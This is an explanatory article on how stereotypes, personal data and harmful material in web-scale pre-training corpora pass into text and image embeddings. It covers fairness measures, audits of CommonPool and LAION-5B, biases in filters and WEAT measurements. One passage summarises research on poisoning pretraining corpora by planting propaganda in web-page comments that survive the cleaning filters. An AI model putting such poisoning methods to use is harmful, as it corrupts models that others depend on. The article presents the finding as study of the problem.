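# How bias, private information and harmful content pass from pre-training data into learned representations

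## What does it mean for a learned representation to contain something from its training data?

A learned representation is a list of numbers that a machine-learning model computes from an input, such as a text or a photograph, and that other software uses in place of the input. Researchers also call it an embedding, a vector or a set of features, and they call the part of the model that computes it the encoder. Most encoders learn from enormous collections of text and images gathered from the web. Those collections include stereotypes, personal details and abusive material, some of which affects the numbers the encoder computes. People who say that an embedding "contains" bias or personal data may mean any of several different problems, which harm different people and need different remedies.

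For example, an applicant for a data analyst job uploads a two-page résumé listing her degrees, her employers, the software she uses and, near the bottom, some years of volunteering at a ballet school. The employer's system runs the text through an encoder, which outputs 768 numbers. A second, much smaller program, the classifier, turns those numbers into a score, and a recruiter reads the twenty résumés that score highest. Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, write this arrangement as z = E(x) followed by C(z), where x is the input, E the encoder, z the representation and C the classifier. C never receives x, so anything about the applicant that affects her score must reach C through z.

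A very simple method can turn a two-page résumé into a fixed number of values. *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening* (Parasurama and Sedoc, 2021), which uses 709,000 résumés from eight American IT firms, gives each word its own vector and averages the vectors of the words for skills, job titles and the like. Newer encoders compute a new vector each time a word appears, based on the words around it, so "Java" has a different vector near "compiler" than near "Indonesia". *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys, 2026) tests both kinds, running the biographies from synthetic CVs through nine pre-trained encoders.

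### Pre-training and reuse

A company or laboratory other than the employer almost certainly built E and pre-trained it, which means giving the encoder a first, general round of training on a large corpus. Pre-training usually uses no human labels, because the task is chosen so that the data already contain the answers.

For text, the classic task is filling in blanks. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) took about 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia, picked 15% of the word pieces at random, hid most of those, and trained a model to predict the originals from the text on both sides. In a sentence like "The nurse put on ___ coat", the model predicts the missing pronoun better if its numbers reflect which pronoun usually goes with nurses in the corpus, so the training objective rewards learning that association in the same way it rewards learning grammar.

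One popular way to train an image encoder is to have it match two views of the same photograph. Software crops, flips or recolours the photograph in two random ways, and training makes the two views' representations more similar; some methods also make the representations of different photographs less similar (Meehan, Bordes and colleagues, 2023, *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?*). An encoder trained this way learns to associate things that appear in the same picture, such as a face and a uniform, or a bird and water. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) scaled label-free image training up to a model with 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets.

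A model can also learn representations by matching images with their captions. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million image-text pairs from the internet and trained two encoders together, one for images and one for text. A batch of N pairs allows N² possible pairings, of which N are real. Training raises the cosine similarity (how nearly two vectors point in the same direction) of the N real pairings and lowers it for the other N² − N. Each batch held 32,768 pairs, so each step involved about a billion pairings. The resulting model, CLIP, can sort pictures into categories it wasn't specifically trained to recognise. The user embeds the category names as text and finds the name whose embedding is closest to the picture's.

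A downstream task is any specific job built on a pre-trained model, like ranking applicants. The approach that takes the least computation is to leave E frozen and train only C. *Label-efficient underwater image classification with logistic regression on frozen foundation model embeddings* (2026) does this with a plain logistic regression as C. Its encoder is a small DINOv3 model derived from one trained on roughly 1.7 billion web images. In fine-tuning, the developer continues training E along with C, using labelled examples from the task. Devlin and colleagues report that each of their fine-tuning results took no more than an hour on one of Google's cloud AI processors. Fine-tuning can alter what E learned in pre-training, whereas a frozen encoder passes it to C unchanged.

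Prompting does not use C. The employer gives the whole résumé to a large language model (LLM) with a written instruction and reads the answer. The model still computes representations internally, but the employer never handles them. Prompting has not made reusable vectors obsolete. *The Embedder's Dilemma* (El Assadi, Muennighoff and Lee, 2026) compared ten LLMs with 26 embedding models on 37 tasks. The best of each kind effectively tied overall, at 77.6 and 77.2 points. The embedding models led on classification, though that comparison slightly favoured them because they had labelled examples and the LLMs had none. One pass through the benchmark cost $154 with the best LLM and 11 cents with an embedding model of comparable quality, so vectors are still the obvious choice for an employer with a hundred thousand résumés to sort.

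### Three meanings of "contain"

Suppose a critic says that the employer's encoder contains information about sex.

The critic may mean group associations. In some word embeddings, "computer programmer" is associated with "man" and "homemaker" with "woman", an example that Parasurama and Sedoc take from earlier research. *From Global to Local* (Ramos, Hirota and colleagues, 2025) lists documented cases in CLIP, including photographs of female astronauts that the model matches more closely with "a smiling housewife" than with "an astronaut". Such associations are properties of the encoder, so a researcher can measure them before the encoder is used on any applicant. They can harm anyone whom a downstream system treats as a member of the group, including people the corpus never mentions. Removing them means moving the vectors until, for example, "programmer" is no nearer to "man" than to "woman".

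Or the critic may mean that someone could tell from the applicant's 768 numbers alone that a woman wrote the résumé. The usual test is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the attribute from representations. Song and Shmatikov trained a network to tell men from women in photographs of faces, then used its last-layer features to predict race, which was not part of the original task. They were right 62% of the time, compared with 43% for always guessing the most common race. On another set of photographs, of 500 people, they could identify the person about a third of the time, compared with 1.4% by guessing.

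Describing this as something "from the training data" is slightly odd, because the applicant's sex comes from her own résumé and training contributed only the encoder that preserves it. Song and Shmatikov found support for this when they retrained the gender classifier on faces of one race only, and its features still separated four races with 61% to 62% accuracy. The risk falls on anyone whose input goes through the encoder, and it grows if somebody stores the vector or sends it elsewhere. Removal, in this case, means changing z so that nobody can predict the attribute from it, while keeping enough information for C to work.

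A representation can also contain training data in a much more literal sense, when the model's weights hold details of one particular training record. Meehan and colleagues took a crop of a training photograph that showed only water, ran it through the encoder, and used the result to reconstruct the black swan in the rest of the picture. With a photograph from outside the training set, the same procedure produced only some kind of waterbird. They call an association memorised if other models, trained on similar data without that one image, would be unlikely to make it, and a correlation if those models would make it too. The link between nurses and "she" in a corpus where most nurses are "she" is a correlation in this sense, because it would remain if any single document were deleted.

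A job applicant's CV from ten years ago might have been on a public web page and ended up in the pre-training corpus. The encoder has memorised the CV if someone who has half of it can use the encoder to recover the other half, but could not do so with an otherwise identical encoder trained without the CV. Memorisation exposes the people whose records are in the corpus, even if they never apply for anything. Removing a record means making the model behave as if it had never been trained on that record, and the straightforward way to do this is to retrain the model without it.

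Fixing one of these problems can leave the others almost unchanged. Parasurama and Sedoc tested word vectors from which earlier researchers had removed a "gender direction" to correct stereotyped associations. They measured how well a classifier could still predict an applicant's sex from a résumé, using AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random woman's résumé as more female than a random man's (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). The AUROC was 0.68 with the ordinary vectors and 0.67 with the treated ones. Deleting the applicant's old résumé from the corpus would also have no noticeable effect on the stereotypes or on how well a classifier could predict her sex from her new résumé.

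### Presence, use and harm

If a probe can predict the applicant's sex from z, the information is present, but C may not use it. Encoders learn a good deal of information that their tasks don't need, as *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found for linguistic properties of sentences. *Representation in large language models* (2025) adds that information a probe can decode may be useless to later layers, and that a failed probe is poor evidence that the information is absent. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) studies use by examining how the information influences the model's behaviour.

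C uses the information mostly because doing so improves its predictions during training. Parasurama and Sedoc name two necessary conditions for a biased screening system: biased hiring data and a model that can tell the sexes apart. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys built both into their experiment. Each of their 24,000 synthetic CVs has a fair suitability score and a gender-biased one, and they trained on the biased score, as an employer with historical records might have to. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large as the encoder, a separate classifier correctly identified gender from the original CVs 99.5% of the time. Of the candidates who belonged in the top 100 by the fair score, the scoring model put about 96% of the men and 47% of the women in its own top 100. When names, pronouns and titles were removed from the biographies, the gender classifier was still right 80% of the time, and the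 scoring model's figures became 86% for men and 71% for women.

So stripping the text narrowed the gap from 49 points to 15, though gender could still be predicted fairly well. The amount of gender information also doesn't reliably indicate the size of the gap. GloVe, an older set of word vectors, gave slightly less accurate gender predictions on the original CVs (97.6%) but a larger gap (63 points). The ranking of encoders deserves little weight, because each model was tuned separately and the reference list had only 100 people, so a few individuals can shift these percentages.

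Whether using an attribute causes harm depends on how the resulting decision affects people. For example, a clinic's model benefits a patient when it uses their sex to pick the right reference range for a blood test, even though sex is a protected attribute (a trait, such as sex, race or age, for which unequal treatment is widely prohibited or suspect). Harm can also occur without C using the attribute. Song and Shmatikov consider systems in which a phone computes z and sends only that to a server, supposedly to protect privacy. Anyone who obtains z can infer race or identity from it, even if C doesn't use either.

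### Why deleting the field does not work

Even if an employer's form doesn't ask for an applicant's sex and she never states it, other features carry the same information. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) explains that this is why "fairness through unawareness", or leaving out the sensitive attribute, fails. It calls these features redundant encodings, though they are more commonly known as proxies.

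Parasurama and Sedoc matched men and women on experience, degree, field of study and skills, so that the classifier could not infer sex from occupation alone. In the IT résumés, "forklift" and "fantasy" were among the words that most strongly suggested a man, and "ballet" and "skincare" were among those that suggested a woman. After they deleted names, gendered words and hobbies, a model based on word counts still predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.75, and a neural network that uses context reached 0.82. When they compared only people who had applied for the same job, the network's AUROC fell only to 0.80.

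Many weak proxies can together predict a person's sex accurately. Suppose a feature follows a bell curve in both sexes, with averages just 0.2 standard deviations apart. The best guess from that feature alone is right 54% of the time. With n such independent features, accuracy is Φ(0.1√n), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives 69% for 25 features and 84% for 100. Real cues overlap, so accuracy rises more slowly, but a résumé has hundreds of them and a good encoder retains many.

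The cues that reveal a personal attribute depend on the attribute and on the language. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, planted stereotyped details in anonymised résumés for jobs in Singapore and asked LLMs to guess the candidates' ethnicity and gender. One model, Gemini 3 Flash, identified ethnicity with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect) of 0.97. Removing all the planted details except languages made little difference, but removing the languages as well lowered the score to 0.13. Hobbies and activities revealed gender instead. In German, grammatical gender can also reveal a candidate's gender, according to *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026). De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, compare the problem of remaining cues to orchestra auditions held behind a curtain. The jury can still hear the players' shoes,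 so some orchestras roll out a carpet.

### Two measures of unequal decisions

We need a measure computed from a system's decisions to say whether it treats the sexes unequally. Let Ŷ = 1 mean that an applicant is shortlisted, let A be the applicant's sex, and let Y = 1 mean that the applicant is actually qualified.

Demographic parity requires the system to shortlist women and men at equal rates, so that P(Ŷ = 1 | A = woman) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = man). The true-positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | A, Y = 1), is the share of qualified people in each group whom the system shortlists. The true-positive gap is the women's rate minus the men's. Hardt and colleagues call a gap of zero "equal opportunity".

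Say 100 men and 100 women apply, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women are qualified. Two screening systems might do this:

| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Men on the shortlist | 45, all qualified | 36, all qualified |
| Women on the shortlist | 30, all qualified | 36, of whom 20 qualified |
| Shortlisting rate, men / women | 45% / 30% | 36% / 36% |
| True-positive rate, men / women | 75% / 75% | 60% / 50% |
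| Gap in true-positive rates | 0 | −10 points |

System 1 fails demographic parity but has no gap. System 2 satisfies demographic parity by choosing carelessly among the women, so a qualified woman does worse than a qualified man. Hardt and colleagues raise this objection to demographic parity, and add that the criterion would rule out even a perfect predictor whenever the groups qualify at different rates.

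The gap in true-positive rates also has a weakness, because it depends on how Y was labelled. If Y comes from an employer's records, it reflects whom past recruiters liked, so it is biased if they were. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys could compare men's and women's recall fairly only because their synthetic data included an unbiased score. Also, z does not appear in the definition of either measure, so nobody can calculate them by inspecting an encoder alone.

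A gap in true-positive rates can also worsen an existing imbalance between the sexes. If a profession is 30% female, and a system recognises 70% of the men in it and 50% of the women, then women make up 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.49), or about 23%, of the people the system correctly identifies. A recruiter who searches with this system sees a profession that looks more male than it is. De-Arteaga and colleagues prove that the scarcer sex's share shrinks in this way whenever its true-positive rate is lower.

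## What sensitive and harmful material is in the corpora, and what do filters miss?

Most large corpora begin with Common Crawl, a nonprofit organisation's archive of web pages. Developers take pages or image links from it, filter them and train on what remains. Even before filtering, the archive does not represent humanity evenly. A small, active minority of users writes most of the web, and people from rich Western countries are over-represented among them, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (2025) cites earlier research that found hate speech on 2–6% of Common Crawl's pages and sexually explicit material on about 2%, some of which survived conventional filtering.

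No one can read a corpus of this size, so auditors search a sample with software and check the results by hand.

### Personal records in CommonPool

In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) audited DataComp CommonPool, a set of 12.8 billion image-text pairs that researchers released in 2023 for training models like CLIP. The release is a table of captions and links, and users run a script to download the images from the original websites. By the time of the audit, people had downloaded DataComp's datasets about 2.2 million times.

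In April 2025 the auditors downloaded a random 0.1% of CommonPool, or 12.8 million image-caption pairs. They ran text-recognition software over the images, then searched the captions and the recognised text with keywords and with Presidio, a Microsoft tool that looks for names, card numbers and other personal details. Presidio often mistook random strings of digits for account numbers, so the auditors inspected the flagged images themselves. They found credit cards with the holder's name and security code, passports, driver's licences, US Social Security numbers and birth certificates, including some children's documents.

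For résumés, the auditors could estimate a total for the full dataset. A keyword search of their sample, a thousandth of the dataset, produced 3,634 downloadable images, of which 805 showed a legible résumé or cover letter that wasn't obviously fake. They then looked for each person online and accepted a match only if a public profile or news story shared the name and at least three other details, such as a job title and a graduation year. That left 168 documents, so the full dataset should contain about 168,000, with a 95% confidence interval of 136,000 to 200,000.

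The headline figure of "at least 136,000" is therefore the lower end of that interval, and it counts only people the auditors could find online. If most of the 805 are real, the total is several times higher. Most of the 168 included a phone number, an email address and a physical address. Some also listed a disability, a criminal record or the birth dates of the applicant's children. More than 100 of the files came from image servers belonging to Bing and Pinterest, so an applicant who deletes her CV from her own site may well leave a copy in the dataset.

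CommonPool's curators tried to protect people by blurring their faces. A detector called SCRFD draws a box around each face it finds, and the download script blurs the area inside unless the user turns this off. Hong and colleagues ran Amazon's commercial face detector, Rekognition, on 100,000 random images. It found faces in 1,445 images where SCRFD had found none. The auditors checked these by hand and confirmed human faces in 854; the rest were drawings or mistakes. Extrapolated to the full dataset, this gives an estimate of 100 to 119 million images with unblurred faces. Most of the faces are smaller than 400 square pixels and would be hard to identify from the picture alone. But the estimate leaves out faces that both detectors missed and images where SCRFD found one face but missed another.

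Even successful blurring probably left clues to people's race and gender. Models that the curators trained on the blurred images could still classify both significantly better than chance, according to Hong and colleagues. The curators suggested that the models were using information outside the face, or that the tool had missed some faces. The audit confirmed that it missed some, but only in 4% or 5% of the images in which Rekognition found a face. Hair, clothing, setting and captions seem the likelier source, much as hobbies and word choice reveal sex in a résumé without a name, although 100 million images with missed faces is still a lot of training data.

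### Illegal images in LAION-5B

CommonPool overlaps heavily with LAION-5B, an earlier dataset of 5.8 billion links that helped train the image generators Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Imagen. The German nonprofit LAION built LAION-5B and ran its own filters for illegal content before releasing it. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the dataset still included links to child sexual abuse material. Fortune (2023) reported more than 3,200 suspected images. LAION (2024) cites a narrower count from the same investigation of 1,008 links that still worked and led to known or likely abuse material.

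LAION withdrew the dataset the day the report came out. To clean it without opening any suspect links, LAION used hashes, which are short codes computed from a file or a web address. Child-protection organisations in Britain and Canada supplied about 16 million hashes of known material, and Thiel supplied about 3,000 more. LAION compared these with the hashes of its own entries and removed 2,236 matches. As a precaution, it also removed some 65 million entries that an automated classifier had scored as very likely unsafe and whose text contained suspicious keywords. It published the cleaned version, with 5.5 billion pairs, in August 2024.

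LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound because many of the matched links were probably dead. The bound covers only material that the organisations already knew about. Hash matching can't find an image that no investigator has seen, and the hashes LAION used can't match a resized copy of a known image, because resizing changes them completely. LAION concluded that current filters alone aren't reliable enough to keep such material out of web-scale data. The cleaning didn't change old copies of the dataset, although LAION urged people who held them to delete or clean them.

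Legal images can also expose private information. Human Rights Watch (2024) found personal photos of 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children in LAION-5B. LAION says that the group sent it 399 links and that it removed every match, though it could confirm private information in only some of them. There was no list of known images to compare against, so someone had to look for children's photos.

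### Signals that owners had not agreed

In *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) checked CommonPool's English-language samples for several signals that website owners and photographers use to object to copying. About 2.5% had a copyright notice in the caption, the picture or the file's metadata, which implies roughly 122 million such samples in the full dataset. Nearly nine in ten of the notices were in the metadata, where a person looking at the picture wouldn't see them.

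Watermarks were more common. The auditors labelled 955 random images by hand and found watermarks on 106, which gives an estimate of 9–13% for the whole set. Watermark detectors did badly on the same images. One had an F1 score of 0.97 on a standard test set but 0.47 on CommonPool, partly because it mistook any writing in a picture for a watermark. Developers would therefore have trouble filtering out watermarked images automatically.

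A site can also post a file called robots.txt, which lists the automated programs that may not fetch its pages. Lee and colleagues collected these files from the 50 domains that supply the most images. Files that mentioned GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler, almost always banned it from the whole site (93% of the samples concerned). Bans on all programs were rare, at 4%. The GPTBot bans don't stop CommonPool's download script, which doesn't identify itself as GPTBot. Hong and colleagues note that the script ignores robots.txt anyway, though it respects tags on individual images. Many of the bans are also newer than the dataset, whose links come from snapshots taken between 2014 and 2022.

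The auditors also report that 60% of samples from the top 50 domains come from sites whose terms of service prohibit scraping, but this figure is less reliable. CommonPool records only the address of each image file, not the page where the image appeared. For nearly half of these samples, that address belongs to a hosting or delivery company such as Amazon, whose terms may be stricter or looser than those of the page.

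### How developers clean text

Developers usually combine several kinds of text filter. With a blocklist, they discard any page or sentence that contains a listed word. A toxicity classifier is a small model trained on labelled examples to score text for abuse. A quality classifier is trained to tell trusted writing, such as Wikipedia articles, from random web pages, and developers keep the pages that resemble the trusted writing. Deduplication removes repeated copies, whatever their content.

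Researchers have published C4, a widely used corpus, with and without its blocklist filtering, so the filter's effect can be measured. The blocklist, which consists largely of sexual terms, removed about 8% of the corpus, cutting it from 395 million documents to 365 million. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) found that it removed 37% of the documents that a classifier labelled as African American Language, the variety of English that many Black Americans speak, reducing their number from 447,032 to 280,604.

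However, when native speakers read a sample of the documents the classifier had picked out, they saw features of the dialect in fewer than half. Many of the others were lists of search terms or rappers' names. So the 37% partly measures the loss of pages about hip hop, including some offensive ones that the blocklist is meant to remove. Even so, Deas and colleagues found a similar bias in newer filters that don't rely on word lists. They ran 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on web text, and 13 were more likely to remove African American Language than the English associated with white Americans.

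The remaining text also poorly reflects how people talk. The readers judged that 51% of the C4 texts in which they recognized the dialect were probably not written by a native speaker. Some came from companies' social media accounts imitating the style. An encoder trained on C4 therefore learns about these speakers from a small and partly fake sample.

Blocklists also affect text about minorities. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested four filters on Common Crawl sentences that mention gender or regional origin. Their sample included only sentences that at least one of the filters had already flagged. Within that sample, the word list used for C4 flagged 77% of the sentences about transgender people and 49% of those about cisgender people, and 61% of those about women and 47% of those about men. These percentages are higher than they would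 be in a sample of all sentences about each group.

*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) gives a better idea of the overall scale, using a broader sample of sentences that name people. The list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. Among women whose mentions harm filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, so some of the difference comes from the filters removing pornographic content as intended.

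Stranisci and colleagues had two linguistics students read 500 sentences and judge whether the flagged text deserved removal. The students would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. One filter had flagged a description of how doctors examine warts. The percentage would probably be lower for flagged text in general, because the researchers deliberately picked sentences on which the filters disagreed. It also rests on the judgments of only two readers.

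### What the text filters leave in

The same filters let through much of what they are meant to catch. Stranisci and Hardmeier trained a quality classifier on Wikipedia, following a published recipe. It removed 15% of all sentences but at most 10% of those that other filters had flagged as harmful. A second version, trained on pages that Reddit users had recommended, removed 45% of all sentences and 31% of the harmful ones. Harmful sentences were *more* likely than average to be kept, presumably because the quality of a page's writing doesn't show whether it is harmful. Toxicity classifiers also disagree with each other. Of the sentences that one common classifier flagged, another flagged only 36%.

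Private information is a bigger gap, since none of the four filters in the 2026 audit was designed to detect it. Stranisci and colleagues ran three guardrail models, which are language models trained to recognise unsafe content, on 257,210 sentences that all four filters had passed. Each guardrail flagged between 3,921 and 10,800 sentences. A third of the flags from Meta's Llama Guard were for privacy. Guardrails make many mistakes, so a privacy flag does not confirm a leak. Some developers run separate tools to detect personal information, but Presidio's record on CommonPool suggests that such tools need a lot of human checking.

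Filters also have trouble with text planted on purpose. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied whether outsiders could get text into a corpus by adding it to other people's web pages, for instance as comments. They inserted text into archived pages, not live sites, and ran these through the cleaning steps of Dolma 3, an openly documented corpus. They estimated that an attempt on a random page would succeed about 0.13% of the time. This rate is small but not negligible, since Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of Dolma 3's documents.

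The filters removed most pages with comments, whether or not the comments were genuine. Among pages whose comments survived text extraction, 5.5% passed every filter when they contained planted text, compared with 7.2% when they had their original comments. Deduplication made no difference. The filters score a whole document on its length, language and general quality, so a few lines of fluent propaganda under an ordinary article barely affect the result. The estimate comes from a simulation of a single pipeline, and websites' own spam defences would probably make the real figure lower.

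### What closed developers do not disclose

All of these audits depended on someone publishing a corpus or the recipe for one. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and datasets published up to 2024, and found no description of harm filtering in the reports for GPT-4, Claude, Grok-2, DeepSeek-V3 and several others. Google's report on Gemini mentioned filtering under the company's own policies, but not in enough detail for anyone to repeat it. LAION criticizes the same lack of disclosure in closed image models. It has some self-interest in doing so, because outsiders could find the illegal links in its own dataset only because the dataset was public. The closed developers also gathered much of their data from the web, so they probably collected similar material, but only they can check how much of it remained after filtering.

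## How does training turn that material into features?

Training adjusts an encoder's numbers to fit regularities in the corpus, such as "nurse" appearing near "she" more often than near "he". The process is easiest to follow in older word vectors, where researchers have worked out much of the mathematics.

### From counts to directions

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

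PMI(w, c) = log [ p(w, c) / (p(w) p(c)) ]

Here w is a word, c is a word that appears near it, and the logarithm is natural. Take an invented corpus that contains 200 pairs of an occupation and a pronoun:

| | she | he |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | 80 | 20 |
| engineer | 20 | 80 |

"Nurse" and "she" each appear in half of the pairs, so by chance they would occur together in a quarter of them. They occur together in 40%, so their score is log(0.40 / 0.25) = 0.47. "Nurse" and "he" occur together in 10%, so their score is log(0.10 / 0.25) = −0.92. The scores differ by 1.39, or log 4, because "she" is four times as common as "he" near "nurse". For "engineer", the two scores are swapped.

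Word2vec, a program that Google researchers released in 2013, turns such regularities into vectors without building the table. Its skip-gram method gives every word two vectors, one for when it is the central word (w) and one for when it is a neighbour (c). For each real pair in the text, the program generates k random pairs. It then adjusts the vectors so that the dot product w·c (multiply the two vectors number by number and add up the results) approaches the log-odds that the pair is real. Real pairs occur at a rate of p(w, c) and random ones at k·p(w)p(c), so the ideal dot product is the log of the first rate divided by the second, which is PMI(w, c) − log k. Levy and Goldberg first showed this in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014).

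For each occupation, subtracting its dot product with "he" from its dot product with "she" cancels the constant log k. That leaves nurse·(she − he) = log 4 and engineer·(she − he) = −log 4. The vector she − he is therefore a direction in the space, with "nurse" on the positive side and "engineer" on the negative side.

A single number per word can represent the whole gap. Each of the four scores in the example equals −0.22 plus or minus 0.69. If "nurse" and "she" each get the number 0.83, and "engineer" and "he" each get −0.83, then the product is 0.69 for "nurse" with "she" and "engineer" with "he", and −0.69 for the other two pairs. The two products are 1.39 apart, allowing for rounding. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) extends this to words with many two-valued attributes. In its model, the log of the co-occurrence rate is a sum with one term for each attribute,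 so each attribute adds its own component to the vectors. This is why "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector close to "queen".

Real word vectors only approximate PMI because they are too short to preserve all of it. *InfiniteWalk* (2020) points out that the original proof assumes vectors at least as long as the vocabulary, whereas a typical word2vec model has 300 numbers per word and a vocabulary of 3 million words and phrases. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) solved the training equations for a close approximation of word2vec in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*. They found that the model learns independent directions one at a time until it reaches its capacity, and that the corpus statistics determine which ones. On Wikipedia, the top directions represent topics. The model therefore learns an association between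 jobs and pronouns only if it is strong enough relative to the other patterns in the corpus, and in practice it is.

### The gender direction

In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) looked for a direction representing gender in word2vec vectors trained on Google News. They took ten pairs of words, such as she–he and daughter–son, and subtracted one vector from the other in each pair. They then computed the principal components of the ten differences, meaning the directions along which the differences vary most. One direction accounted for most of the variance, and they took it to represent gender.

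On the simpler she–he line, the occupations at the female end included homemaker, nurse and receptionist, and those at the male end included maestro, skipper and philosopher. Crowd workers in the United States rated how stereotyped each occupation was, and their ratings correlated moderately with the positions on the line (rank correlation 0.51). The average absolute cosine between 327 occupation vectors and the gender direction was 0.08, compared with about 0.046 expected for two random directions in 300 dimensions. Gender is therefore a small part of a typical occupation's vector, though a larger part for the jobs at either end.

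Counting word pairs directly would have given the wrong gender association for some words. Bolukbasi and colleagues note that "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", since writers tend to mention what they think is unusual. The vector for "nurse" is still closer to the female words, because training fits it to all of the word's neighbours. For the same reason, gender affects the distances between words whose definitions don't involve it. "Receptionist" is closer to "softball" than to "football", and the researchers attribute 67% of its similarity to "softball" to the gender direction.

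### A test borrowed from psychology

Psychologists use the Implicit Association Test (IAT) to measure how quickly people pair concepts. Most people are faster when flowers share a button with pleasant words than when insects do. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, a draft of the paper they published in 2017, replaced reaction times with distances between word vectors. Their Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) uses two sets of target words, X and Y, such as flowers and insects, and two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. For each target word w,

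s(w, A, B) = mean over a in A of cos(w, a) − mean over b in B of cos(w, b)

The effect size is the difference between the two target sets, in standard deviations:

d = [mean over x in X of s(x, A, B) − mean over y in Y of s(y, A, B)] / standard deviation of s over all the target words

The largest possible d is 2. To get a p-value, the researchers split the target words into two equal sets in every possible way and count how often the difference is larger than it is for the original sets.

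Caliskan-Islam and colleagues applied the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) to GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion tokens from Common Crawl, and reported finding every documented human bias they looked for. European American names were closer to pleasant words than African American names were (effect size d = 1.41), and male names were closer to career words than female names were (d = 1.81). These associations run in the same direction as the human results, but the researchers warn against comparing the effect sizes numerically, because a human effect size describes variation between people, whereas the "subjects" in WEAT are words.

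The same vectors contain accurate statistics. Across 50 occupations, association with female words correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of American workers in that job who were women. So the vector for "nurse" partly reflects how many nurses are women. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues argue that no algorithm can separate prejudice from other regularities by itself, because an association is a prejudice only if acting on it causes harm. On this view, someone has to decide which associations a hiring system shouldn't use.

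### The same test on images

Steed and Caliskan (2020), in *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*, replaced the words with pictures but kept the same formula for d. They tested two encoders trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs without the labels. iGPT learns by predicting the next pixel, and SimCLRv2 learns by matching altered views of the same photograph.

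| Association | GloVe (words) | iGPT | SimCLRv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers–pleasant, insects–unpleasant | 1.50 | 0.34 | 1.69 |
| Male–career, female–family | 1.81 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Male–science, female–arts | 1.24 | 0.44 | −0.10 (not significant) |
| European American–pleasant, African American–unpleasant | 1.41 | −0.62 (not significant) | −0.57 (not significant) |

Steed and Caliskan tested two encoders for 15 human biases and found eight in at least one of them. They counted any p-value below 0.1 as significant, which is lenient, but all eight also pass the usual 0.05 threshold in at least one encoder. The racial-attitudes test was not significant in either encoder, and both estimates were in the opposite direction from the human result. Yet both encoders associated white faces with tools and Black faces with weapons. All seven tests with no significant result used fewer than ten pictures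 per group, so they could easily have missed a real association. The weapon test used only six faces per group, so its result may depend heavily on those particular photographs.

An encoder can test positive for bias without having learned a stereotype. *A Multidimensional Analysis of Social Biases in Vision Transformers* (2023) found that many of the apparent biases in an encoder's early layers, including those about skin tone and weight, were connected to simple properties such as pixel brightness. *Privacy-preserving Object Detection* (2021) ran the image test on an untrained network with random weights and still got significant results in some categories. It concluded that the results for combinations of race and gender were probably false positives. An untrained network is an easy control to run, and an association that also appears there comes from the test pictures or the network's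 structure, not from the corpus.

### Why the loss keeps whatever is predictable

The PMI formula doesn't exactly describe newer encoders, whose vectors depend on context, but their training rewards much the same thing. Training reduces a quantity called the loss, which is usually −log of the probability that the model assigns to the correct word.

Suppose the model must fill the blank in "The nurse said ___ was late", and the pronouns follow the invented counts. If the model ignores the occupation, it gives "she" and "he" 50% each, and its average loss is log 2, or 0.69. If it uses the occupation, it gives them 80% and 20%, and the average loss falls to 0.50. The difference of 0.19 equals the average PMI of the pairs, 0.8 × 0.47 + 0.2 × (−0.92). In general, using an attribute lowers the average loss by the amount of information it adds about the hidden word beyond what the rest of the sentence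 provides. The formula does not account for whether the attribute is fair or relevant to anyone's later use of the encoder.

Tracking the sex of the particular person in the text lowers the loss more than tracking the stereotype about their occupation. If an earlier sentence calls the nurse "Maria" or "my husband", the model can predict the pronoun almost perfectly and remove nearly all of the 0.69 loss. This helps explain why classifiers can recover an applicant's sex from the vector of a résumé even when the occupational stereotype suggests the opposite sex. Memorising a phone number that appears on one web page lowers the loss only when training reaches a copy of that page, so the overall pressure to memorise it is weak, though it grows with every duplicate.

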